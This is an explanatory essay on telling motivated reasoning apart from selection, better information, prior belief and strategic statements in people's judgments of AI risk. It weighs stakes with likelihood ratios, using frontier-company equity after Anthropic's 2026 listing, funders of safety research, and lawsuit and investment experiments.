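# Detecting motivated reasoning in judgments of AI risk and benefit

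## What motivated reasoning is and what can be mistaken for it

Motivated reasoning is forming or defending a belief because one wants it to be true, without noticing the influence of that wish. Psychologists have argued about it for decades, mostly with examples from health, politics and people's opinions of themselves. People in the dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) now regularly accuse each other of it. Some expect AI to cure diseases and make the world far richer. Others expect it to cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and many think both outcomes are possible. Nobody can settle the dispute by observation, since the outcomes lie in the future, so each camp examines the other's stakes. A stake is anything a person gains or loses if others accept a conclusion, such as equity, salary, grants, status or a life's work.

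It is easy to find out that someone has a stake in a question about AI, but much harder to show that the stake distorted their judgment, because several innocent processes produce the same signs.

### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

Most later research starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990). Kunda defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion, whatever it may be, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion.

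Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential without making any answer more attractive, for instance by warning participants that they will have to justify their judgments to others. Participants who get this warning rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The warning makes no difference if it comes after people have read the evidence, even if they have not yet judged it. But wanting to be accurate does not always improve judgment. In one experiment that Kunda describes, it made people more likely to let irrelevant details dilute a prediction, because they thought harder and used those details too.

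On Kunda's account, people with a directional goal try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw that conclusion only if they succeed. The wish affects which memories come to mind, which rules of inference seem to apply and which flaws in a study stand out. For example, a student who hopes to do well recalls past successes more readily than past failures, and then feels that the record supports the hope. Psychologists call this the illusion of objectivity, because the student does not see that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind.

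Motivated reasoning has limits. In a 1989 experiment by Sherman and Kunda, heavy and light coffee drinkers read a study in which caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Those who had reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated the methods as less sound, but they still rated the strong parts above the weak parts. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) concludes from more recent work that people's wishes can affect their beliefs most when information is ambiguous, and least when reality will soon expose a mistake. For example, there is little point in believing oneself a great athlete if the next race will disprove it. Estimates of the risk from advanced AI are highly open to motivated reasoning, whether the estimate is 1% or 90%, because the evidence can be read in several ways and no outcome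 will soon show who is wrong.

The words "without noticing" in the definition need a qualification. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people sometimes know they are biased and approve of it, provided the reason is moral. Participants held some beliefs they thought morally good while admitting they lacked evidence for them. When the experimenters induced morally motivated reasoning, participants noticed the influence and still judged that they were reasoning as they should. Somebody who thinks it reckless to assume that AI is safe, or disloyal to doubt one's colleagues, may likewise knowingly apply an uneven standard. Asking people about their reasoning can reveal this kind of bias, but those who haven't noticed their bias will sincerely deny it.

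### Who accuses whom

The most familiar charge is that staff at frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example), play down the danger because their pay and self-respect depend on the work being acceptable. The forum essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* drew a long reply from someone who works at OpenAI, who reported that people there do justify their work by arguing that someone else would do it if they stopped. Another commenter observed that employees at many AI companies believe their own company would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. It is unlikely that all of them are right, though any one of them might be.

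Critics also accuse the companies of the reverse, exaggerating risk for publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse. Some researchers saw the announcement as a publicity stunt, because calling a product too dangerous to release implies that it is powerful. Both charges can be fair, since a company's staff and its press office are different people with different audiences. But a critic who reads reassurance as self-interest and alarm as advertising could explain any statement a company made this way, so the actual statement is no evidence for the explanation.

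Safety advocates hear a similar charge about their donors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, depends on donations, which would be hard to raise if it announced that the problem had turned out to be small. Academics more often have a stake in a theory. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the late 1990s that neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, cannot reason reliably by themselves, so someone could reply to his scepticism about current systems that he is defending his life's work. *Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) illustrates motivated reasoning in general with this type of case, in which a researcher who has spent years on one framework dwells on small flaws in rival theories and overlooks the same flaws in their own.

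Any of these charges could be true, but each points only to someone having a stake in the question and reaching a conclusion that suits it. That can have causes other than motivated reasoning.

### Four other explanations

Suppose a survey finds that staff at frontier AI companies are more optimistic about AI than academics are. Motivated reasoning would produce that result, but so would each of the following.

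**Selection.** A selection effect is a difference between groups that exists because people with certain beliefs joined, stayed or answered a survey. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* contains a small model of how this could work. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of destroying the world, and people's estimates of that chance vary at random. If a company hires only people whose estimates are low enough for them to accept the plan, all its staff will sincerely but wrongly think the plan is good. It would be false to accuse these employees of motivated reasoning, because their wishes did not affect their beliefs. Selection can also skew opinion the other way at an organisation that hires people because they are worried. An outsider deciding how far to trust the average opinion of either group should care about selection nearly as much as about motive.

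**Better information.** Staff may be more optimistic because they know more, since they see unreleased models and internal test results. Access does not guarantee that they know more, however. The same essay describes how a company could leave everyone ignorant of a danger that takes three facts to recognise, if three teams each hold one fact and seldom talk. The OpenAI employee doubted that this kind of separation explains much about who worries at OpenAI, but agreed that teams in a large company drift apart without anybody planning it.

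**Different prior beliefs.** People may judge the same evidence differently because they held different beliefs before seeing it. Kunda recounts that this was the most damaging objection to research on motivated reasoning in the 1970s, because critics could attribute any result that psychologists explained by a wish to what the participants already found plausible. For example, smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the United States Surgeon General's report on smoking. They may have wanted the report to be wrong, but they may also have thought smoking was fairly safe before reading it, and perhaps smoked for that reason.

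Kunda ran an experiment in 1987 that helps separate motivated reasoning from the effect of prior belief. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risk as serious. Among men, the amount they consumed made no difference. The men were a useful comparison group because they had no stake in the claim but presumably held much the same opinions about caffeine as the women, which makes prior belief a poor explanation of the pattern. Comparing company staff with academics doesn't isolate the effect of a stake in this way, because the two groups also differ in information and prior belief.

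A newer approach measures the wish and the belief separately. In a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto, described by Hutmacher and colleagues, participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then graded the methods of an invented study of the policy, and only some of them knew its results. Both the prior belief and the wish affected the grades. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that this still does not fully separate the two, because either one may influence the other.

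A **strategic statement** is a claim someone makes for its effect on listeners, whether or not the speaker believes it. The charge over GPT-2 is an accusation of this kind. A chief executive who privately expects trouble but publicly promises abundance is making a strategic statement, and so is a campaigner who quotes a higher probability of disaster than he believes. They differ from motivated reasoners, who believe their claims and would repeat them in a diary.

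### When harder scrutiny is rational

A stronger version of the objection from prior beliefs is that the pattern has another cause and is also not a fault. This argument draws on Bayesian reasoning, in which a person combines new evidence with everything they learned before.

The usual test case is a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with different methods, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they do not. Each side found more fault with the study that contradicted its view and became more confident in that view. This looks like a clear case of bias on both sides.

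In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly asks what the participants did wrong. One possibility, which he takes from an argument of Saul Kripke's, is that they reasoned as dogmatists. A dogmatist who believes that executions deter crime reasons that evidence against a true belief is misleading, so he may ignore any evidence that they don't. Kelly thinks this is plainly unreasonable, and he illustrates why with two equally reliable authorities who contradict each other. The dogmatist believes whichever he meets first and dismisses the other, but the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe.

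But people in these experiments examine unwelcome evidence more closely rather than ignoring it, which makes them more likely to find any flaws it has. Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defended this habit to MIT News, saying that it makes sense to scrutinise surprising information more than unsurprising information. People have limited time, and a result that conflicts with much of what they know is more likely to contain a mistake. Scrutiny alone is therefore not unreasonable, whether it comes from an engineer who has watched hundreds of uneventful deployments and checks an alarming paper's methods line by line, or from a researcher who has spent years collecting examples of AI failures and does the same with a company's reassuring safety report.

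The strength of this defence depends on where the earlier beliefs came from. If the engineer and the researcher got theirs from sources they picked because they liked them, extra scrutiny of conflicting evidence only protects the original error. Some philosophers and psychologists hold to a stricter standard regardless of where the beliefs came from, and say a study's methods should be graded the same whatever the study found. Hutmacher and colleagues note that no experiment can decide between the two standards, since the disagreement is about how people ought to reason.

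The Bayesian defence works less well for some patterns. Jettinghoff reports four studies in which people judged good information harshly when they disliked it, and were also ready to count an anecdote or one non-expert's opinion as evidence when it favoured their side. A firm prior belief may be a reason to think a welcome anecdote is true, but it is not much of a reason to count the anecdote as evidence.

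The order in which people receive information offers another test. A Bayesian given the same information should reach the same belief, whatever order it came in. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reports two experiments based on this idea. In the first, participants read reasons for and against real American ballot proposals, and learned either before or after the reasons which party's politicians backed the proposal. These endorsements moved people a good deal, but their timing made no difference, so there was no sign that party loyalty had distorted how participants read the reasons. The second experiment left out the parties and randomly assigned each participant to argue for or against the proposal. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely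 to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% among participants who knew their side from the start.

The result comes from hour-long debates about ballot proposals, so it may not apply to AI forecasts or to positions held over a career. Still, it suggests looking for motivated reasoning in people who joined a company or a campaign before studying the risks, because they learned which side to argue before reading the evidence. It also makes strategic statements harder to distinguish from motivated reasoning, since a spokesman who begins by saying things for effect may come to believe them.

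### How much an observation counts

Because so many explanations are possible, an observation counts as an indicator of motivated reasoning only if it fits motivated reasoning better than it fits the rival explanation. The likelihood ratio measures how good an indicator is. It is the probability of the observation under motivated reasoning divided by its probability under the rival explanation.

*Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

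Odds compare how likely two explanations are. If motive and selection seem equally likely before the observation, the prior odds are 1 to 1. The posterior odds are the odds after taking the observation into account.

In the survey example, finding that company staff are more optimistic than academics is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, even though it is exactly what the accuser predicted, because selection alone makes the finding almost as likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of this finding is 0.8 if motivated reasoning is at work and 0.7 if only selection is, since a company that attracts optimists will also employ optimists. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.7, or about 1.14. Someone who began with a 50% probability of motivated reasoning should move to about 53%.

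The opposite finding would have been slightly more informative. With the same invented numbers, the chance that staff are *not* more optimistic is 0.2 under motive and 0.3 under selection. That ratio of 0.67 would lower the probability of motive from 50% to 40%.

Weak indicators can add up if they are independent. Five independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.14, multiply to about 1.95, which would move the same person from 50% to 66%. But five surveys of the same companies are not independent. If selection explains the first, it very probably explains the other four, so multiplying their ratios counts one fact five times.

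A better indicator is one that would be unlikely if the rival explanation were true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers follow people from before they are hired and find that they grow more optimistic afterwards. If this shift has a probability of 0.6 under motive and 0.2 under selection at the point of hiring, the likelihood ratio is 3, and even odds become a 75% probability of motive. But new staff also gain better information, and if that would produce the same shift with a probability of 0.5, the ratio of motive to learning is only 1.2, which is weak evidence. A likelihood ratio compares only two explanations, so evidence against selection is not necessarily evidence against the others.

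The probabilities are also judgments, so a person who wants a certain verdict can skew them toward it. Writing them down before seeing the result helps prevent this.

### A motive does not refute an argument

Even if good evidence shows that someone's optimism about AI comes from the value of their shares, the optimism may still be correct. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. An engineer with a fortune in equity may argue that a safety test is sound and publish the test, the data and the code. Anyone can then check the argument, and its validity doesn't depend on the engineer's finances. The same is true when someone whose salary depends on donors who fear a catastrophe argues that one is likely.

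Much of what people say about AI, however, is testimony that gives a listener nothing to check, such as "I have seen the internal results and they are reassuring." Its value depends on whether the speaker would have said something else if the facts had been different. Suppose a disinterested engineer would call a system safe with a probability of 0.9 if it is safe and 0.2 if it is not (these numbers are also invented). Her statement has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises a listener's probability that the system is safe from 50% to 82%. An engineer with a large stake might call it safe with a probability of 0.95 if it is and 0.8 if it is not. His statement has a ratio of 1.19, which raises the listener's probability from 50% to only 54%.

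The 0.8 justifies the discount because it reflects a reason to think the stake changes what he would say. The existence of a stake is not enough. The discount can at most reduce his claim to no evidence at all. If he would call the system safe no matter what, the ratio is 1, and his claim is not evidence of either safety or danger. People who have caught an opponent in a conflict of interest often miss this and treat the opponent's claim as a reason to believe the opposite.

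Published arguments usually contain some testimony as well, because a reader who can check every step must still trust that the writer has left out nothing important. On Kunda's account, a directional goal biases reasoning through this kind of omission, since people retrieve only part of what they know. A writer's known stake in the conclusion is therefore a fair reason to look for evidence on the other side, even when every sentence in the argument holds up.

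Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses the word "debunking" for the practice of rejecting what people report by attributing biases to them, and asks how often it can rationally protect a belief from disagreement. But anyone can debunk an opponent in this way. Little and Nunnari remark that both sides of a political dispute often end up equally confident that they are reading the information rationally and that the other side is biased. A person who discounts a company scientist's word because the scientist holds equity has to apply the same standard to a safety researcher with a grant, a professor with a reputation to protect, and himself, though his own stake is the hardest for him to see.

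## Recording who gains from which conclusion

To apply the same standard to every group, an investigator records each group's stakes before looking at what it believes about AI. The record lists what the group's members stand to gain or lose and which conclusion that should push them toward. Ideally, one person records the stakes and another collects the beliefs, so that neither can adjust one to fit the other. The record is a prediction of what motivated reasoning would look like in that group, not evidence of it, and the group's beliefs may contradict the prediction.

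### Why the direction comes first

As the charges against OpenAI showed, a critic can blame equity both for denials of danger, which help a company avoid regulation, and for warnings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff give a low estimate of the danger with a probability of 0.8 if equity biases them and 0.5 if it does not. One low estimate then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and raises the probability that equity biases staff from 50% to 62%, while one high estimate has a ratio of 0.4 and lowers the probability from 50% to 29%. A critic who decides which way equity biases staff only after reading each estimate will use the ratio of 1.6 every time, so after five employees he will be 91% sure of bias whether their estimates were high or low.

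He could instead admit that he doesn't know the direction of the bias and expect biased staff to split evenly between low and high estimates. But unbiased staff also split evenly in this example, so the ratio is 1 and he learns nothing from their estimates.

The same problem came up in an online discussion of forecasts by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, mostly on geopolitics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters rated the risk from AI much lower than participants chosen for their expertise in the subject did. One explanation was that experts benefit from making their field sound dangerous. A commenter objected that he could as easily say AI developers benefit from playing down the danger, since that protects their profits and reputation. He added that the same argument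 could be made about nuclear war or climate change. He thought motivated reasoning might still explain part of the gap, but he wanted further evidence.

Share prices don't settle the direction of a company's interest either. Soon after Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) classed the news as neutral, because the delay might postpone a product but the safeguards might increase trust. The shares opened that day at $96.62, up from a previous close of $91.88. But investors also expected the company to join an important stock index, so the rise is weak evidence of how they saw the delay.

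The direction of a person's incentive is usually clearer when the claim is narrower. Knowing that someone holds equity in their company doesn't let us firmly predict whether they will say that AI in general could cause a catastrophe. We can predict much more firmly whether they will judge that the company can safely release its next model, since a "no" costs the company sales. If the direction is still unclear, it should be recorded as "no prediction", and nothing the person says on that claim should count for or against the charge of motivated reasoning.

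### Company staff and the Anthropic listing

Staff stakes in frontier companies used to be hard to value because the shares did not trade publicly. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company priced them at $83 each. Early reports put the public sale at $81 billion, but the banks then exercised an option to buy more shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives final totals of about $93.5 billion from the public sale and $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies.

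Reports of Anthropic's market value differ because they count different shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the value at the first day's closing price at about $1.3 trillion for shares already issued, or $1.8 trillion including shares that staff and others have a right to receive. The share price then fell as low as $73.85 before reaching a record $122.18 on 3 December, which values the company at about $1.63 trillion according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Any record of the size of someone's stake should include a date, because an employee with $1 million of shares at the offer price had about $890,000 at the low point and $1.47 million eight days later.

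NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports an estimate that the company's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion in equity. That averages about $44 million each, but the average is a poor guide to any one person's stake. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites one research firm's estimate that around 2,800 employees could hold $1 million or more in vested shares (those they fully own), and another firm's that 598 could hold at least $100 million. These outside estimates don't all count the same thing, but they suggest that a survey that grouped all Anthropic staff together would mix people with enormous stakes and people with modest ones.

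Staff cannot sell all their shares quickly. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that they could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. The seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026). So employees who still held most of their shares in December 2026 were not necessarily showing faith in the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that before the listing, would-be buyers struggled to find employees willing to sell. That reluctance was better evidence of what staff thought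 the shares were worth.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, though some reports describe the pledge as 80% of their wealth. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that the company's prospectus describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. The founders will jointly keep 50.1% of shareholder votes even if they give away nearly everything. A founder with $20 billion who honours the pledge keeps $4 billion. That founder personally gains less from a rise in the share price but still has an incentive to favour one, because the causes they care about would also receive more.

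OpenAI's staff may soon be in a similar position. In June 2026 the company filed preliminary papers for a listing, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had delayed the plan. The Paypers reports that a listing could come as early as 2027 and that OpenAI was seeking private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Claims that companies make around such sales need a separate test, because many may be strategic.

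### Investors and suppliers

Many of Anthropic's investors also sell to it. The seven companies in the private sale included Google and Nvidia, which each agreed to buy $10 billion of shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) notes that several of the seven could also benefit from Anthropic's demand for chips and cloud services. Amazon is both an investor and a supplier on a larger scale. According to Fortune (2026), it booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic has promised to buy chips and cloud services worth over $100 billion from Amazon within a decade.

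A chip seller's likely bias is easier to identify than that of an AI company's staff. Nvidia earns money whichever developer succeeds, so it has little reason to defend one company's safety record. It loses money if governments or developers conclude that AI companies should train fewer or smaller models. Google is harder to classify because it owns part of Anthropic and competes with it. Its stake should make it optimistic about demand for AI, but its opinion of Anthropic's models is hard to predict from these interests.

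### Stakes that are harder to price

Some academics depend on companies for grants, computing time or future jobs, which should push them toward a favourable view of what companies do. Academics without industry money have stakes too. Someone who studies discrimination or privacy competes for attention and funding with people who study extinction, so she gains from low estimates of extinction risk and high estimates of the harms she works on. Many academics also own a little of Nvidia or Microsoft through a pension fund, but a holding that small predicts almost nothing about their judgments.

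Critics of safety organisations funded by grants point out that these organisations need worried donors. Professional sceptics, who write and lecture on the failings of current AI, lose readers and reputation if progress is fast, so they have a reason to doubt catastrophes that require very capable machines, but not to doubt harms from unreliable ones.

Superforecasters seem to have the weakest stake. Their reputation depends on accuracy, so on questions that resolve within a year or two, they have little motive except to be right. Forecasts about the year 2100 will be scored too late to matter to them. They also earned their reputation on questions where expecting little change is often right, and they might not like to hear that this habit fails for AI. That suggests a small bias toward low estimates.

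For each group, the table gives the predicted direction of the error that its stake would cause. An entry is not evidence that the group makes that error.

| Group | Main stake | Estimate of catastrophic risk | Another claim affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-company staff with equity | Share price, pay, self-respect | Lower for their own company's models; no prediction for AI in general | Higher estimate of AI's economic value |
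| Investors and chip sellers | Share price, sales | Lower where the risk would justify less computing | Higher estimate of future demand |
| Academics with industry money | Grants, computing time, jobs | Lower | Higher estimate of how useful company research is |
| Academics without industry money | Their own theory or topic | Depends on the topic, so recorded person by person | Higher estimate of the problems they study |
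| Grant-funded safety organisations | Grants, sense of purpose | Higher | Lower estimate of the danger from a donor's own company |
| Professional sceptics | Reputation, readers, fees | Lower where the risk requires very capable AI | Lower estimate of the pace of progress |
| Superforecasters | Record of accuracy | Slightly lower | Slightly lower estimate of the pace of change |

### Who pays for the evidence

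The surveys and tournaments that could test these predictions also have sponsors. The most important is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose money comes mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given more than $580 million to build a field of researchers studying catastrophic risks from AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

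Open Philanthropy spends some of its money on measuring opinion about AI risks. Its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* records a grant of $10,080,000 to the institute that ran the XPT. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists another $6.3 million over three years. Open Philanthropy gave a further $1,071,000 to create a panel of AI experts, which matches the description of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey begun in 2025. Together these grants come to about $17.5 million.

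Superforecasters in the XPT gave low estimates of risk, which would have disappointed a funder who wanted high ones. The institute published the estimates anyway, and the funder later paid for a panel that would question superforecasters again. This is some evidence that the money doesn't determine the results. It is weaker evidence about whether the money determines the choice of subject, because a funder who cares about AI risk will pay for more questions about it whatever the answers are.

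AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has faced the charge more directly. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected the group's funders, including Open Philanthropy, of influencing how it framed the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, objecting that some questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments against expecting extinction.

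She answered the funding charge at more length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She wrote that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one funder. Much of the money goes to respondents, to persuade people with no special interest in the subject to answer. She argued that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please a sponsor.

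The first argument is weak if the willing funders share the same worry about AI, because displeasing one might then displease them all. The second is better, but it concerns who answers the survey, and Dietterich's complaint was about what the survey asks. On that point, Grace notes that half the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. This doesn't remove the assumption Dietterich disliked. Letting sceptics write some of the questions would test how much the wording matters.

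### Safety donors with AI shares

Some of the largest donors to work warning about AI have also had money in AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to KSL, a spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Sam Bankman-Fried, who funded work on AI risk before his conviction for fraud, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which put $500 million into Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reports that the stake later sold for $884 million, which went toward repaying FTX's customers. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has personal ties to Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and now works there.

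Future donations will tie the two sides more closely. According to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, TechCrunch estimates that Anthropic's employees may have pledged about $23 billion in shares to charity and that the company's matching contributions could add $53 billion. Much of this will probably go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations. The technology site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies will therefore depend on the companies' valuations.

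That conclusion seems right about the money, but safety groups won't necessarily start to deny danger. A group that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff still gains if people fear AI, but it has reason to avoid concluding that Anthropic is especially dangerous or should stop. An investigator who recorded only "higher risk estimates" as the conclusion that benefits safety groups would miss this, and might count a group's mildness toward Anthropic as proof that it is unbiased.

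### A coding sheet for individuals

Surveys of AI experts may never have asked respondents whether they own shares in AI companies. AI Impacts compared its respondents by gender, by where they took their first degree and by whether they worked in industry or academia. Working in industry is a poor substitute for data on equity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of industry respondents and a tenth of academics own a meaningful stake, and that owning one lowers a person's risk estimate by 10 percentage points. The two groups would then differ by only 4 points, less than half the real effect of owning a stake.

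For people whose stakes are public, an investigator can fill in a sheet by hand. This one covers Amodei and Grace.

| | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Katja Grace, AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Size of stake | About $20 billion in shares at the offer price, 80% of it pledged to charity | Her job and reputation; one survey grant of $345,000 went to the organisation, much of the survey money to respondents |
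| Date acquired | From 2021, when he co-founded the company | Has led the survey since 2016; Open Philanthropy was funding the group by June 2022 |
| Direction | Toward judging Anthropic's own models safe to train and sell; no prediction for AI in general | Toward findings that make AI risk look worth studying |
| Disclosed? | Yes, in the listing documents | Yes, the funder publishes its grants and she discusses them |

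The value of Amodei's shares is a Reuters estimate reported in Mint, and the survey grant figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

The date someone acquired a stake matters because the stake cannot have caused a belief they already held. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought it took safety too lightly, and that most early employees came from the AI safety community. Their equity therefore does not explain why they first worried about AI, though it could explain why they kept believing that Anthropic should build it.

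Once the directions are fixed, either person's record can count against the accusation of motivated reasoning. If Amodei repeats that advanced AI might destroy humanity, that gets no weight on the sheet, whether it sounds like advertising or candour. If he holds back a profitable model that outside evaluators consider safe, that counts against the accusation. If Grace's next survey finds less concern about extinction and she publishes it as prominently as the last one, that counts in her favour.

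## How much stakes change beliefs in fields where this has been measured

A coding sheet gives the direction in which a stake should bias someone's judgment, but not the size of the bias. Stakes can't explain much of the dispute about AI if they typically move an estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, but they might explain most of it if they move the estimate from 10% to 1%. Researchers have measured the effect of stakes in lawsuits, investment games, company forecasts and medical studies, and we can use their results to roughly guess how large the effect is for people who work at AI companies.

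### Handing out stakes at random

The best way to measure how a stake changes people's beliefs is to assign it at random. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each volunteer and give those who get heads a reason to want a certain conclusion. Before the toss, the two groups have the same beliefs and temperaments on average. Nobody chose their own stake, so neither selection nor prior belief can explain a difference that appears afterwards. If everyone then reads the same documents, better information can't explain it either. Chance could still explain it, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

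Random assignment makes the likelihood ratio much larger than the 1.14 in the earlier survey example, because the main rival explanation is then a chance difference between the groups. If chance would produce the finding with a probability of 0.05 and motivated reasoning would produce it with a probability of 0.8 (invented numbers again), the ratio is 16, which raises a 50% probability of motivated reasoning to 94%.

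People randomly assigned to a side may still say whatever helps it rather than what they believe. Researchers try to prevent this by paying for accurate answers, so that people lose money if they exaggerate. Researchers also can't give participants careers or fortunes, which limits what we can learn from their experiments about people who have them.

### Taking one side of a lawsuit

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired up 98 business students and randomly made one member of each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both read the same 27 pages about the case and knew that the other side had them too. They then guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and a close guess earned them money or points toward a course grade. After that they had 30 minutes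 to agree on a settlement, with a higher grade for a better result. Each side lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes they took, and if they never agreed, the judge's award stood.

The judge had awarded $30,560. Among the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's. That is about five and a half times the standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. In earlier experiments with the same case, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'. The size of the disagreement also predicted whether pairs would settle, averaging $6,562 among those who did and $41,800 among those who never did.

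An earlier experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), varied when participants learned which side they were on. Pairs who knew their roles while reading about the case settled less often than pairs who learned them afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and got largely the same results. Everyone had the same stake by the time they bargained, so the difference must have come from reading the evidence with a side already in mind. Little and Nunnari's debaters were likewise more biased when they knew their side from the start.

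*Creating Convergence* also tested a remedy by asking the other 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before guessing the award. The gap between plaintiffs and defendants shrank to $4,676, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. This supports Kunda's view that wishes bias judgment mainly by keeping some of the evidence out of mind. In an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

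The guesses were probably sincere, since participants earned more for accurate ones and a bad guess could lead them to fail to settle, which was expensive. But these were students with a course grade at stake, and they held their roles for less than a day. There is some evidence that the bias persists with experience. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, describe a field study in Pennsylvania in which teachers' unions and school boards made self-serving judgments about what was fair. The negotiators weren't randomly assigned to their sides, however, so selection is again a possible explanation. The bias can also occur when the stake is someone else's. Stark and Milyavsky, who randomly assigned 468 law students to represent one side of a simulated injury case, note that earlier research had found both lawyers and law students prone to overconfidence when they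 act for a client.

### Taking risks that fall on other people

Unlike a plaintiff, an AI company's staff gain if a risky project succeeds, while other people may bear much of the harm if it fails. Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2023), in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, recreated this situation in a Berlin laboratory with 286 participants and studied the half they had randomly assigned to be investors.

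In each round, an investor saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, too short a time to count them. The investment would succeed if there were more red dots than blue. The investor estimated the probability of success and decided how much of €8 to invest. Investors bore the whole loss from a failed investment in one condition and a quarter of it in the other, where an anonymous partner who could gain nothing bore the rest. The same people took part in both conditions and saw grids with the same numbers of red dots in different patterns, so the researchers could compare each person's estimates and investments across conditions.

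When a partner would bear most of the loss, investors' estimates of the chance of success were about 4 percentage points higher, and they invested about 13 percentage points more of their money. Most of the increase in investment was a direct response to having less to lose, but Bosch-Rosa and colleagues attribute about a third of it to the higher estimates.

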